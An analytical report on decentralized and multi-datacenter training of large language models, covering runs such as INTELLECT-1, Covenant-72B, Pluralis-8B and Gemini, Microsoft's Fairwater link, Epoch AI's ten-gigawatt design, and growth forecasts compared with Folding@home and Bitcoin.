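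Subnet 3 continued under the name Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz reported plans to train a trillion-parameter model there, about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state would take 16 terabytes, or the memory of about 11 servers with eight B200s each. The new team would therefore need participants with much more GPU memory, a way to split the model among them, or a design that uses less memory.

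### Distributing reinforcement learning

Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-2, distributed reinforcement learning work instead of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts automatically, and updates the model to make successful attempts more likely. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

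Generating attempts at problems suits slow links much better than pretraining does. A worker downloads the model, tries the problems and sends back text, which is much smaller than the model. Workers need not exchange gradients or activations with one another, so one that disconnects loses only its own attempts. They can also use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they can keep working while the next version downloads.

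The downloads are still large. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbit/s. A single 24 GB gaming card could not hold the model at this precision, but a group of cards could. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system for broadcasting new versions to workers and ways to check that untrusted workers ran the right model and chose their output honestly.

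The workers used four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the model, partly because Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that all scored the same. Those groups gave no information about which approach was better, but discarding them meant the workers had to generate more attempts for each update. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that hundreds of nodes can supply most of the compute for reinforcement learning, but weak evidence about pretraining at that scale, because the hard part of pretraining is keeping many copies of a model in agreement, and a much smaller group of nodes did that.

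INTELLECT-3 used more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Prime Intellect trained it centrally. Epoch AI expects its success to lead to larger decentralized runs. That is possible, since the training method also allows distant workers, but the INTELLECT-3 run did not test this. Only INTELLECT-1 pretrained a model across sites, so the three INTELLECT models are not a series of ever larger decentralized runs.

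### Coalitions of larger clusters

The participants in these runs were small. INTELLECT-1's servers had eight GPUs each, and Covenant-72B's peers usually seem to have had about the same number. There is no public record of a low-communication run in which each partner supplied thousands of GPUs. There also seems to be no public record of national computing centres or universities training a large model together by these methods.

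The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) has two case studies: Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s, and INTELLECT-1, which used at most 112. A coalition of several institutions with a few thousand GPUs each would fall between them in size. Proposals for such coalitions include calculations, one of them a worked example with ten partners, but no such run has been completed.

Results from small servers carry over only partly to larger partners, which finish their steps sooner and so need to merge more often. Eight B200s took 20 minutes to complete the 30 steps in a Covenant-72B round. A partner with 1,000 B200s, working equally efficiently on the same amount of text, would take about ten seconds. Over a 4 Gbit/s link, it would need about four seconds to receive each other partner's update. Four such partners would spend longer communicating than computing, unless they trained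 a larger model, used larger batches or merged less often.

Institutions could avoid much of this problem with better connections. At 100 Gbit/s, which many research networks offer, a partner could receive the other three updates in about half a second. A small coalition would also have few replicas. Charles and colleagues found that using four reduced quality only slightly, whereas Covenant-72B merged an average of 17.

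The technical evidence is therefore fairly encouraging for a few well-connected institutions, though no run has tested such a group. There is much less evidence on whether they would agree on a model, commit their machines for months and keep to the schedule when another project needs the GPUs. INTELLECT-1's sponsors could leave without much harm because each supplied one server. If four institutions contributed equally, losing one would remove a quarter of the compute.

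Covenant AI has proposed expanding towards smaller machines. In The TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*, Dare and Steeves discuss HeteroLoCo, a system that would combine datacenter servers with groups of older or consumer GPUs. Each group would act as one participant, and its members could share the rewards, as cryptocurrency miners do in a pool. Obeidi and colleagues' experiments with compressed pipelines support parts of this idea at small scale. But Covenant-72B did not include such groups, so its results do not show how well home computers would perform in them.

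## One developer's runs across its own campuses

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B merged their replicas rarely because their participants could not speed up the internet connections between them. A company that owns the datacenters at both ends of a link can install a better one, then train across them in nearly the same way as inside a single datacenter. These runs are far larger than any done on pooled clusters.

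### Google's published runs

Google has given the clearest account of such a run. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the first Gemini generation, on TPUs "across multiple datacenters". The TPUs were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096 chips. The team split the model across the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, with all replicas updating in step. According to the paper, Google's network was fast enough for this ordinary synchronous method.

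One program directed the entire run, and a compiler scheduled the data exchange between pods in advance so that most of it overlapped with computing. This scheduling requires predictable step times, which a developer can expect from identical chips it controls. Pluralis-8B's trainers, by contrast, constantly had to adapt to whichever machines responded quickly.

Most of the team's account is about breakdowns. Training runs usually recover by restarting from a copy of the model saved periodically to storage, but at this scale that would have wasted too much time. The team instead kept spare copies of the training state in memory and recovered from those, which raised the share of time spent on useful new steps from 85% to 97%.

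Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way, on several pods of 8,960 newer chips each, again in multiple datacenters. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. After each failure, the system dropped the broken section and resumed within tens of seconds, where it would previously have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, though about 4.5% of the steps were repeats. Covenant-72B's reported figure is similar, at 94.5%, but its peers synchronized only once every 30 steps, while Google's pods synchronized at every step.

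Google does not give the distance between the datacenters in either report. A "datacenter" can be a single building, so both runs could have stayed on one campus. Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 run did. It guessed from the release date that the run took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 2 to 20 pods could deliver in 100 days using 20 to 200 MW. Two to four neighbouring buildings could house those pods, perhaps at Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If this is right, Google has shown that synchronous training works between buildings, but nobody outside the company knows whether it has tried it between cities.

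In at least one test over a longer distance, Nvidia used a similar strategy in May 2025 to train a 340-billion-parameter model between two datacenters 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. A test is weaker evidence than a completed run because it may be too short for the failures that Google describes to occur.

### GPT-4.5 and Fairwater

There is less evidence about OpenAI's runs. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in a conversation about GPT-4.5 that the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI "had to go to multicluster training". *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, includes a transcript. In the transcribed passages, Tootoonchian does not say where the clusters were or how often they synchronized. He describes the run as at the edge of what OpenAI could keep up with, and he wanted better fault tolerance before the next tenfold increase.

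Several clusters can share a campus, so "multicluster" does not establish that the run spanned several campuses. OpenAI's official documents do not resolve this. OpenAI credits "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" in *Introducing GPT-4.5* and uses the same phrase in *Introducing GPT-5*. In the system card's section on training, OpenAI (2025) mentions neither clusters nor datacenters. Kryś and colleagues may well be correct to list GPT-4.5 as a case of one party in many locations, but the public statements support only "many clusters".

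Microsoft has been much more open about its plans for long-distance training. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected two of its Fairwater datacenters, one in Atlanta and one in Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft explained in *Infinite scale* (2025) that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the network would use several gigawatts, and that Microsoft had spread it over several regions to get enough electricity. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, described "a network of sites supporting that one job".

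The announcement came before Microsoft officially opened the Wisconsin site in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), so the two sites could hardly have shared a large training job the previous November. An earlier ServerNews report describes the Wisconsin site as connected to the one in Georgia, with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips running. None of these announcements names a model trained across both sites. Fairwater shows that a developer expects to train over 1,100 km and has paid for the fibre, but it is not yet evidence of a finished run.

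The most quoted figure about Fairwater, 120,000 miles of fibre, describes Microsoft's national AI network, though SiliconANGLE placed the fibre inside the Atlanta facility. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the network combines new fibre with older lines that Microsoft bought and repurposed. The telecom industry normally counts fibre miles by the strand, so one mile of cable with 288 strands makes 288 fibre miles. If Microsoft did the same, and all 120,000 miles lay between Wisconsin and Atlanta, the route would have about 170 strands, or 85 pairs. With the equipment that Epoch AI assumes in its own design, they would carry about 4.4 petabits per second (Pbps, or 1,000 terabits per second) each way.

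The actual link between the two sites must have less capacity, because the fibre also serves other sites. But a tenth of that capacity would move the gradients of a 2-trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, in about 70 milliseconds. Light covers the distance in about 6 milliseconds. A training step at this scale can take seconds, so the two sites could plausibly synchronize after every step.

### What analysts add

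*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), from SemiAnalysis, describes two Google regions. The first has three sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. The analysts expected these four sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. They expected the second region, three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025. They also write that Google's software can already train one model synchronously across several campuses in a region. Google's own reports confirm that the software exists and that training used "multiple datacenters", but they don't confirm which campuses were involved.

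Patel and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect very large campuses and train across the country. Fairwater's fibre links support the claim about connecting campuses. There is less support so far for their prediction that developers would move away from synchronous training as runs spread out. They proposed a hierarchy in which neighbouring buildings synchronize often, campuses within about 100 km less often, and distant regions least. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, though probably over too short a distance to count against the idea.

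As part of their case, they put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and considered this delay hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. But data parallelism between sites incurs the delay only once per step, and 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a five-second step.

Bandwidth is the better argument for merging less often. Patel and colleagues calculate that campuses in one region could exchange the weights of a model with 100 trillion parameters, at 32 bits per parameter, in 0.64 seconds at 5 Pbps. They expected only 1 Pbps between regions, so the exchange would take 3.2 seconds, which is a long pause to add to every step.

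### A ten-gigawatt run on paper

No developer has documented a completed run over such distances, so the best evidence that one could work at very large scale is Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design. John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra, had said that some places could readily support one gigawatt but that five would take work. Epoch AI therefore began by looking for gas power plants in the eastern United States that run only when demand peaks. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, has nearly 800 MW to spare and generates only 2% of what it could in a year.

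Epoch AI's design has 23 sites, though accounts of the study differ on the number, probably because its subtitle mentions "a dozen". Each has between 307 and 779 MW of spare capacity. Together they have just over 10 GW, whereas the 12 largest would supply only 6.3 GW. Two pairs of plants are about a kilometre apart or less, so the 23 sites are in 21 places. Epoch AI uses the plants to indicate the amount of power that companies could find nearby, and does not expect these particular ones to be available.

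The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each batch has 1.1 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the critical batch size for that much data. Training therefore takes 1.8 million updates, which must average about 4.8 seconds each to finish in 100 days.

The sites merge their gradients around a ring. They cut the gradient into 23 pieces and pass them in both directions, each site adding its own numbers, until every site has the full sum. Each link carries roughly one gradient's worth of data each way, however many sites take part. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 1.15 petabits, which takes about 190 milliseconds to send at 6 Pbps. The 4,800 km of fibre adds 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI rounds the total to 220 milliseconds. With merges that short, a 100-day run would take less than five days longer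 even if the chips stood idle during each one.

The network is cheap beside everything else:

| Item | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fibre and its installation | $290 million |
| Switches at the 23 sites | $120 million |
| Datacenter construction | $90 billion |
| 51,000 racks of Nvidia chips | $150 billion |

Fibre and switches therefore add less than half a percent to the cost of construction. The estimate seems to leave out the optical transceivers, which convert a switch's signals into light for the long lines. At 800 Gbit/s each, a 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 at either end, or 345,000 around the whole ring. If they cost $10,000 each, a figure chosen only for illustration, the network would cost nine times the estimate. That would still be under 5% of the construction budget, so the network would be a small part of the total even if the estimate is far too low.

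The batch size matters more. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch of 1.1 billion tokens from other researchers' results, and it is 17 times the largest that DeepSeek v3 used. If batches larger than DeepSeek's 63 million tokens didn't help, the sites would need about 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds, and a merge of 0.2 seconds would lengthen the run by nearly 80%. More bandwidth could shorten the merge, but not below the 24 milliseconds that light needs for the trip, which is 9% of such a step. The sites would then need low-communication methods.

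Reliability could also push a developer towards methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets the rest of a run continue when one part fails. When 23 sites all wait for one another, one broken link stops them all. OpenAI describes this problem in its own training clusters, where a single late transfer can hold up the whole job and leave GPUs idle. Google does not lack bandwidth, so its interest in Decoupled DiLoCo is most likely about handling breakdowns.

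Mixed hardware is a smaller obstacle. Microsoft intends its network to connect different generations of supercomputers, so the sites will not all run at the same speed. Patel and colleagues point out that a developer can give a smaller campus a proportionally smaller share of each batch and weight its gradient accordingly. This is easy when one company knows every machine's speed in advance.

### Bigger campuses first

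Epoch AI concluded that the ten-gigawatt run was feasible, but it expected companies to prefer one large site where they could get one. A single campus has fewer links that can fail and needs no permits for fibre across state lines. It can also use any method that works across distant sites, as well as some that need too much communication to work across them.

The arguments on the other side are mostly about power. Utilities hesitate to build for a huge customer that might go bankrupt, and a request to connect more than 200 MW to the grid takes over 55 months to process. The highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Companies can generate their own electricity, but Epoch AI knew of no AI datacenter planned with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 GW of new datacenters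 if they cut back for 22 hours a year, which favours spreading sites to wherever the grid has spare capacity. A synchronous run could handle these cuts by moving part of the batch from the affected site to the others.

Epoch AI is vague about when companies would switch from single sites to linked ones. In its subtitle, it says developers will probably reach "multi-gigawatt levels" on single sites first. In the text, it expects single sites of up to a gigawatt and linked sites for anything over 10 GW, but leaves open what companies would do between those sizes.

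Single campuses have kept growing so far. Epoch AI's 2025 study used xAI's Colossus, at 350 MW, and OpenAI's Abilene site, at 240 MW, as examples. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 MW. Under the study's assumptions about chips and efficiency, a site of that size could deliver roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer with such a campus could do a much larger run than those of 2025 without using a second campus.

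Ten gigawatts is still more than ten times the size of Colossus 2. Crusoe, a datacenter company, claimed that its 1.8 GW project in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 GW, but that is only the company's plan. The power problem that motivated the study remains, but the largest sites have not reached the size at which Epoch AI expected it to determine whether developers split training across campuses.

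Microsoft started before that point, building a very large site in Wisconsin and the fibre to Atlanta at the same time. This is the main evidence against the idea that companies will build big campuses first and linked ones later. Epoch AI's cost figures make Microsoft's approach sensible, since a link costs a small fraction of what the buildings cost and is worth having as a backup even for a company that prefers to train in one place. Other companies are preparing too. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes Virgo, a network design that Google introduced in 2026 to treat a whole campus of datacenters as one system, and equipment that Cisco and Marvell are developing to connect clusters in different regions.

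### Little of this carries over to other arrangements

Volunteer swarms and pooled clusters do not have links this fast. The 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's design is 1.5 million times the speed of INTELLECT-1's fastest connection. Sending a single update of the 72-trillion-parameter model over INTELLECT-1's connection would take more than three days.

Pools usually could not afford their own fibre, either. Fibre adds little to a ten-gigawatt developer's costs because each kilometre serves tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Covenant-72B had about 24 peers at a time, and at Own Your Mind's estimate of up to $320,000 per server, their minimum equipment was worth less than $8 million, which would pay for burying about 130 km of fibre. Leasing capacity on existing lines would be cheaper, but the pool would have to pay every month.

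Outside a single company, Epoch AI's calculations might apply only to a coalition of states or large institutions that each have thousands of GPUs, since such a coalition could afford dedicated fibre. But to train as Google does, its members would have to let one program direct all their chips.

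## Forecasts from growth trends and from other computing networks

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast how large training runs over the internet could become. The forecast covers volunteer swarms and pooled clusters together, but not companies training across their own campuses. It relies on a growth trend and on comparisons with other networks that pool computers. Both the trend and the comparisons look different when one separates swarms from clusters.

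### The forecast

Epoch AI found that the compute used by decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20x a year. The largest training runs of any kind had recently grown about 5x a year. Training runs over the internet still used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

If both rates held, internet runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of 4 each year. Epoch AI expected them to catch up in five and a half years, in mid-2031. A gap of exactly 1,000x would close in five years, at the end of 2030. The trend alone therefore only narrowly supports Epoch AI's conclusion that internet runs will not reach the frontier this decade.

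The conclusion looks safer considering how long such growth could last. Epoch AI compared training networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with Bitcoin. It concluded that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000x, which would allow 50 to 5,000x as much training compute if runs also lasted longer. It also said the current growth rate could continue for 3 to 6 years.

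Those durations don't fit the growth rate. At 20x a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Three to six years would be right at 4x a year, the rate at which the gap closes, so Epoch AI may have used the wrong rate.

With the shorter durations, even the highest ceiling would stop the growth by late 2028, at runs of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Frontier runs would have reached about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then if they stayed on trend, some 30 times more. Epoch AI's numbers support its pessimism about this decade better than its own calculation does.

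### Growth in each arrangement

Epoch AI put the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A 600,000-fold rise to that level implies a starting point of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2020, which a single H100 at INTELLECT-1's efficiency could complete in 4 to 42 minutes. Growth from such a small experiment is little evidence of what happens at larger scales.

The 2021 Bengali model sahajBERT is a better starting point for volunteer swarms. It trained for eight days at 1.8 times the speed of a server with eight V100s, so that server would have needed 14.4 days. A V100 peaks at about 125 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. If 30% of that went into useful work, the run took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

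| Run | Arrangement | Finished | Training compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | Volunteer swarm | 2021 | 4 × 10²⁰ (rough estimate) | 1.3 million |
| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled clusters | November 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Consilience checkpoint | Pooled clusters | 2025 | 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Pooled clusters | By March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
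| Pluralis-8B | Volunteer swarm | June 2026 | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |

If the sahajBERT estimate is roughly right, training over the internet grew at least several hundred-fold within about a year of Epoch AI's starting point. From mid-2021 to the end of 2025 it grew only about 3x to 5x a year, no faster than frontier training. The 20x-a-year average comes largely from the jump between a small experiment and the first model people wanted to use.

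The later growth also came partly from organisations with better equipment starting to take part. sahajBERT's volunteers mostly used one free cloud GPU each, while the runs at the top of Epoch AI's range used servers with eight datacenter GPUs. The growth rate between them therefore does not show that a swarm of single-GPU machines grew that fast.

Swarms alone have grown more slowly. Pluralis-8B used about 80 times as much compute as sahajBERT and finished five years later, which is growth of about 2.4x a year. The sahajBERT estimate is uncertain, but growth was between 2x and 3x a year if its GPUs did useful work at anywhere from 10% to 60% of their peak. In both runs, the organisers' own machines supplied roughly half of the compute.

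Pluralis-13B, from September 2026, is newer than Pluralis-8B but used less compute. Pluralis describes it as a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens. If the 13B in its name is the number of parameters, the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixth of the figure for Pluralis-8B.

Among pooled clusters, Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. That is growth of nearly 5x a year measured between the runs' end dates, which were about 16 months apart, or almost 10x a year measured between their start dates, which were 11 months apart. Consilience falls between them, but it stopped at 6% of its planned tokens, so its total reflects when Nous Research gave up on the plan as much as what the network could do.

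Two data points don't establish a trend, and the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. If pooled clusters grew 5x a year, they would keep pace with the frontier and stay 1,000 times smaller, but at 10x a year they would catch up in about ten years. Both calculations assume the frontier keeps growing at its recent rate.

The organisers' caps on participation also shaped these totals, and a developer who wanted a larger run could have tried a higher limit.

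Multi-campus runs have no separate growth rate because they are part of the frontier. Epoch AI's list of models trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google trained across multiple datacenters in 2023. That is more than twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The Gemini figure is imprecise, and the datacenters may have been close together. But if that run counts as decentralized, decentralized training reached the frontier in 2023.

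### How large the gap is now

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Pluralis-8B used about a sixteen-thousandth. Outside contributors to Pluralis-8B supplied roughly 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, about one forty-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Avraham and colleagues report that the contributors' machines had a combined 3.1 terabytes of GPU memory near the end of the run, slightly more than two of Covenant-72B's eight-GPU servers.

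The compute estimate for Grok 4 is the least certain number in these comparisons. Epoch AI labels the compute figures in its database of large models by confidence, and even those labeled "Confident" may be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. An error of that size would put Covenant-72B's gap with Grok 4 anywhere from about 350x to 3,000x, and Pluralis-8B would still be far behind.

The comparison is also out of date. Epoch AI's summary of its research still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes none from 2026. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed models released in 2026. If the frontier kept growing at Epoch AI's rate of 5x a year after July 2025, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026 and 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by June. Covenant-72B would then have been about 3,000 times smaller than the frontier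 at its release, and Pluralis-8B about 75,000 times smaller.

That extrapolation is plausible for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. Epoch AI also reports that frontier runs have become about 1.4x longer each year. Multiplied together, the two trends give growth of 4.6x a year.

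Frontier training runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. If companies did not compensate with more chips, frontier growth would slow to about 3.3x a year. Pooled clusters growing at 5x would then gain on the frontier, but closing a 1,000-fold gap would still take about 16 years.

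Models differ less in quality than in compute, because developers get more from each operation as methods and data improve. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Covenant-72B took about one and a half times as much compute but scored 67.1 on MMLU, compared with about 44 for GPT-3. This is one reason Epoch AI expects decentralized runs not to trail very far behind the frontier, even though it doesn't expect them to match the frontier's compute.

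### Folding@home and the limits of volunteers

Folding@home is the largest project of its kind. At its peak during the COVID-19 pandemic, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI multiplied this by 100 days to get about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is similar to its estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI took this as one indication of how large a decentralized training network could become.

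This calculation assumes that volunteers' machines would spend all their time on useful arithmetic, but Epoch AI counted only 30% of the chips' peak performance when it rated Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta.

Leaving out utilization matters a lot in a comparison with GPT-4. According to *GPT@home*, an essay from Gensyn, a start-up building a network for decentralized machine learning, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 A100s with a combined peak of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and used 32–36% of that peak. To match GPT-4 in 100 days, Folding@home's volunteers would have had to use almost 100% of their own peak, which no developer comes close to even inside a datacenter.

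At 30% utilization, Folding@home's peak capacity would give about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Pluralis-8B averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 22% of its GPUs' combined peak. At 22% utilization, Folding@home's total falls to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times Covenant-72B's compute and a hundredth of Grok 4's. Both totals assume that the volunteers could have sustained their peak capacity for more than three months.

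Folding@home's work suited home computers much better than training does. Volunteers' computers ran its protein simulations in idle time, and a slow or disconnected machine delayed only its own simulation, whereas in a training swarm other machines may be waiting for that machine's activations. Gensyn explains that SETI@home, an earlier project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent each volunteer a separate batch of data, and the machines never had to communicate.

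The figures may also refer to different kinds of arithmetic. Molecular simulations on GPUs mostly use 32-bit numbers, while Gensyn's GPT-4 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster. If Folding@home reported 32-bit throughput, the same devices could have had a higher peak throughput for training, which would offset some of the loss from lower utilization.

Folding@home's device count is more informative than its total throughput. Gensyn puts the count at 2 million, so the average device supplied about 1.2 TFLOP/s. The machines in Pluralis-8B's middle stages, where all the outside contributors worked, had an average 16-bit peak of about 350 TFLOP/s. Most Folding@home devices must have been ordinary computers without a powerful GPU. Few would have met Pluralis' minimum of 24 GB of GPU memory, so most could not have joined a run like Pluralis-8B.

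Folding@home's record could also be far too low as a ceiling if volunteers had better hardware. If 2 million people each brought a machine like those in Pluralis-8B and ran it at the same 22%, they would deliver about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than twice Grok 4's compute. The estimate ranges from 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on which machines join.

Folding@home is good evidence that a cause can recruit 2 million devices, but it did so during a pandemic, when many people were at home and wanted to help with research on the virus. A swarm of powerful devices could be far smaller, but their owners would have to want the model enough to give up an expensive card for days or weeks. Gensyn argues that volunteer projects are limited compared with commercial ones because volunteers pay for their own electricity and hardware.

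### Bitcoin and the limits of paid networks

Bitcoin miners compete to solve puzzles with specialised chips, and the network rewards the winners with new coins. Epoch AI used the value of the miners' equipment to estimate how much hardware a network could attract by paying its participants.

Epoch AI started with a figure from IREN, which operates large mining sites. IREN put the cost of one exahash per second (10¹⁸ puzzle attempts per second) at $30 million, with about $19 million for mining machines and $11 million for buildings and power equipment. The whole network was running at about 943 exahashes per second, so rebuilding it would cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounded to $30 billion.

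The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for a site of about one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated that such a site could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's compute. The implied cost per gigawatt agrees reasonably well with Epoch AI's study of company datacenters, which put the cost of ten gigawatts of chips and buildings at $240 billion, or $24 billion per gigawatt.

Mining chips can do almost nothing except hashing, so the Bitcoin network is better compared with AI datacenters by dollar value. It is worth about as much as one very large AI datacenter. Gensyn writes that blockchain networks can gather compute "often several orders of magnitude greater than the largest cloud training clusters". If Gensyn means Bitcoin mining, that can only be true if one counts hashes as FLOP.

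Bitcoin is also a poor model of a volunteer swarm, because industrial operators with cheap electricity do most of the mining. With the machines that IREN described, the network would draw about 14 gigawatts, more than the 10-gigawatt training run that Epoch AI designed for a large company. Bitcoin resembles a swarm in that anyone can join without approval, but its big participants are more like the server operators who trained Covenant-72B than like owners of gaming cards.

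A steady income of 450 newly issued bitcoins a day supports all that equipment. At an illustrative price of $100,000 each, that comes to about $16 billion a year. A training network would need to offer comparable sums to attract comparable investment, and the money would have to come from people who pay for the model or speculate on the network's token. Covenant-72B used a few dozen servers, far less than Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment.

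Bitcoin miners can work independently, as Folding@home's volunteers did. If half the miners left, the other half would keep solving puzzles without having to merge any results. The Bitcoin comparison gives an idea of how much hardware people will buy for a reliable reward, but no evidence that they could use it to train one model together.

### What the range of 30x to 3,000x means

The low end of Epoch AI's range of 30 to 3,000 comes from unpaid volunteers with ordinary computers, and the high end comes from a paid network that industrial operators dominate. The range therefore doesn't express uncertainty about a single quantity with a likely value somewhere in the middle. A rise in Bitcoin's price would not make a volunteer swarm 100 times more likely to reach the high end, and a coalition of firms with datacenters isn't limited by people's goodwill.

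Epoch AI puts the throughput of the largest active network, Covenant AI's, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 15 times what Covenant-72B delivered while it was running. The range does not follow from that figure either. The table shows how much room for growth each starting point leaves.

| Ceiling | Throughput (FLOP/s) | Growth from 9 × 10¹⁷ | Growth from Covenant-72B's 6.1 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3x | 40x |
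| Folding@home at 30% of its peak | 7 × 10¹⁷ | None | 12x |
| Bitcoin's equipment budget spent on AI chips | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 390x | 5,700x |

Epoch AI's own range of 30x to 3,000x would require a starting point of roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Epoch AI mentions Prime Intellect's network as an example in the same sentence, so it may have used a figure for a network other than Covenant AI's. Perhaps by coincidence, its range is much closer to the column based on what Covenant-72B delivered than to the one based on Epoch AI's own figure for Covenant AI.

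The correction raises both ends of the range because existing networks are smaller than Epoch AI thought. This makes the forecast look more favorable to decentralized training, but the ceilings have not changed.

### The world's supply of AI chips

Epoch AI also considered the stock of AI chips, which at the end of 2025 was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. The largest datacenters had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest must sit idle at times, and Epoch AI suggested that decentralized developers might be able to use this idle capacity, though it thought they could only ever reach a fraction of it.

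A very large training run would need only a small fraction of the world's AI compute. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 97,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the world's supply, assuming they run at 30% of their 8-bit peak. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

However, most of the remainder was not idle. Google, Meta and cloud companies' customers use a great deal of it, and a chip that is free for one night is of little use to a run that needs it for three months. The supply consists of datacenter chips, so it is relevant to pooled clusters, whose members own or rent such chips, but has almost no bearing on home computers.

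The supply of computing power limits how far the growth trends can continue. If Epoch AI's two trends continued until they met in mid-2031, the frontier run and the decentralized run would each use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The computing power of the chips that companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year. If the world's total supply grows at the same rate, each run would need more than 25% of it for 100 days. Gensyn extrapolated an older trend to a frontier run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and estimated that even this smaller run would take 20 million H100-equivalents, more than existed worldwide in 2025. The 2031 catch-up date is an extrapolation of growth rates and a poor forecast, because it requires two runs of 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

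### Ten partners with 5,000 GPUs each

A coalition of institutions that already have datacenter chips could do far more than any pooled run so far. Suppose ten partners each commit 5,000 H100-equivalents to one training run. Gensyn's figure of 15.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 16,000 H100s means about 10¹⁵ per chip at 16 bits, and an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits. The compute is then

50,000 chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 30% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

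The last number is 100 days. Ten replicas learn about 1.6 times less efficiently than one if Epoch AI's formula holds slightly beyond the eight replicas tested. Dividing the total compute by 1.6 gives the equivalent of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training.

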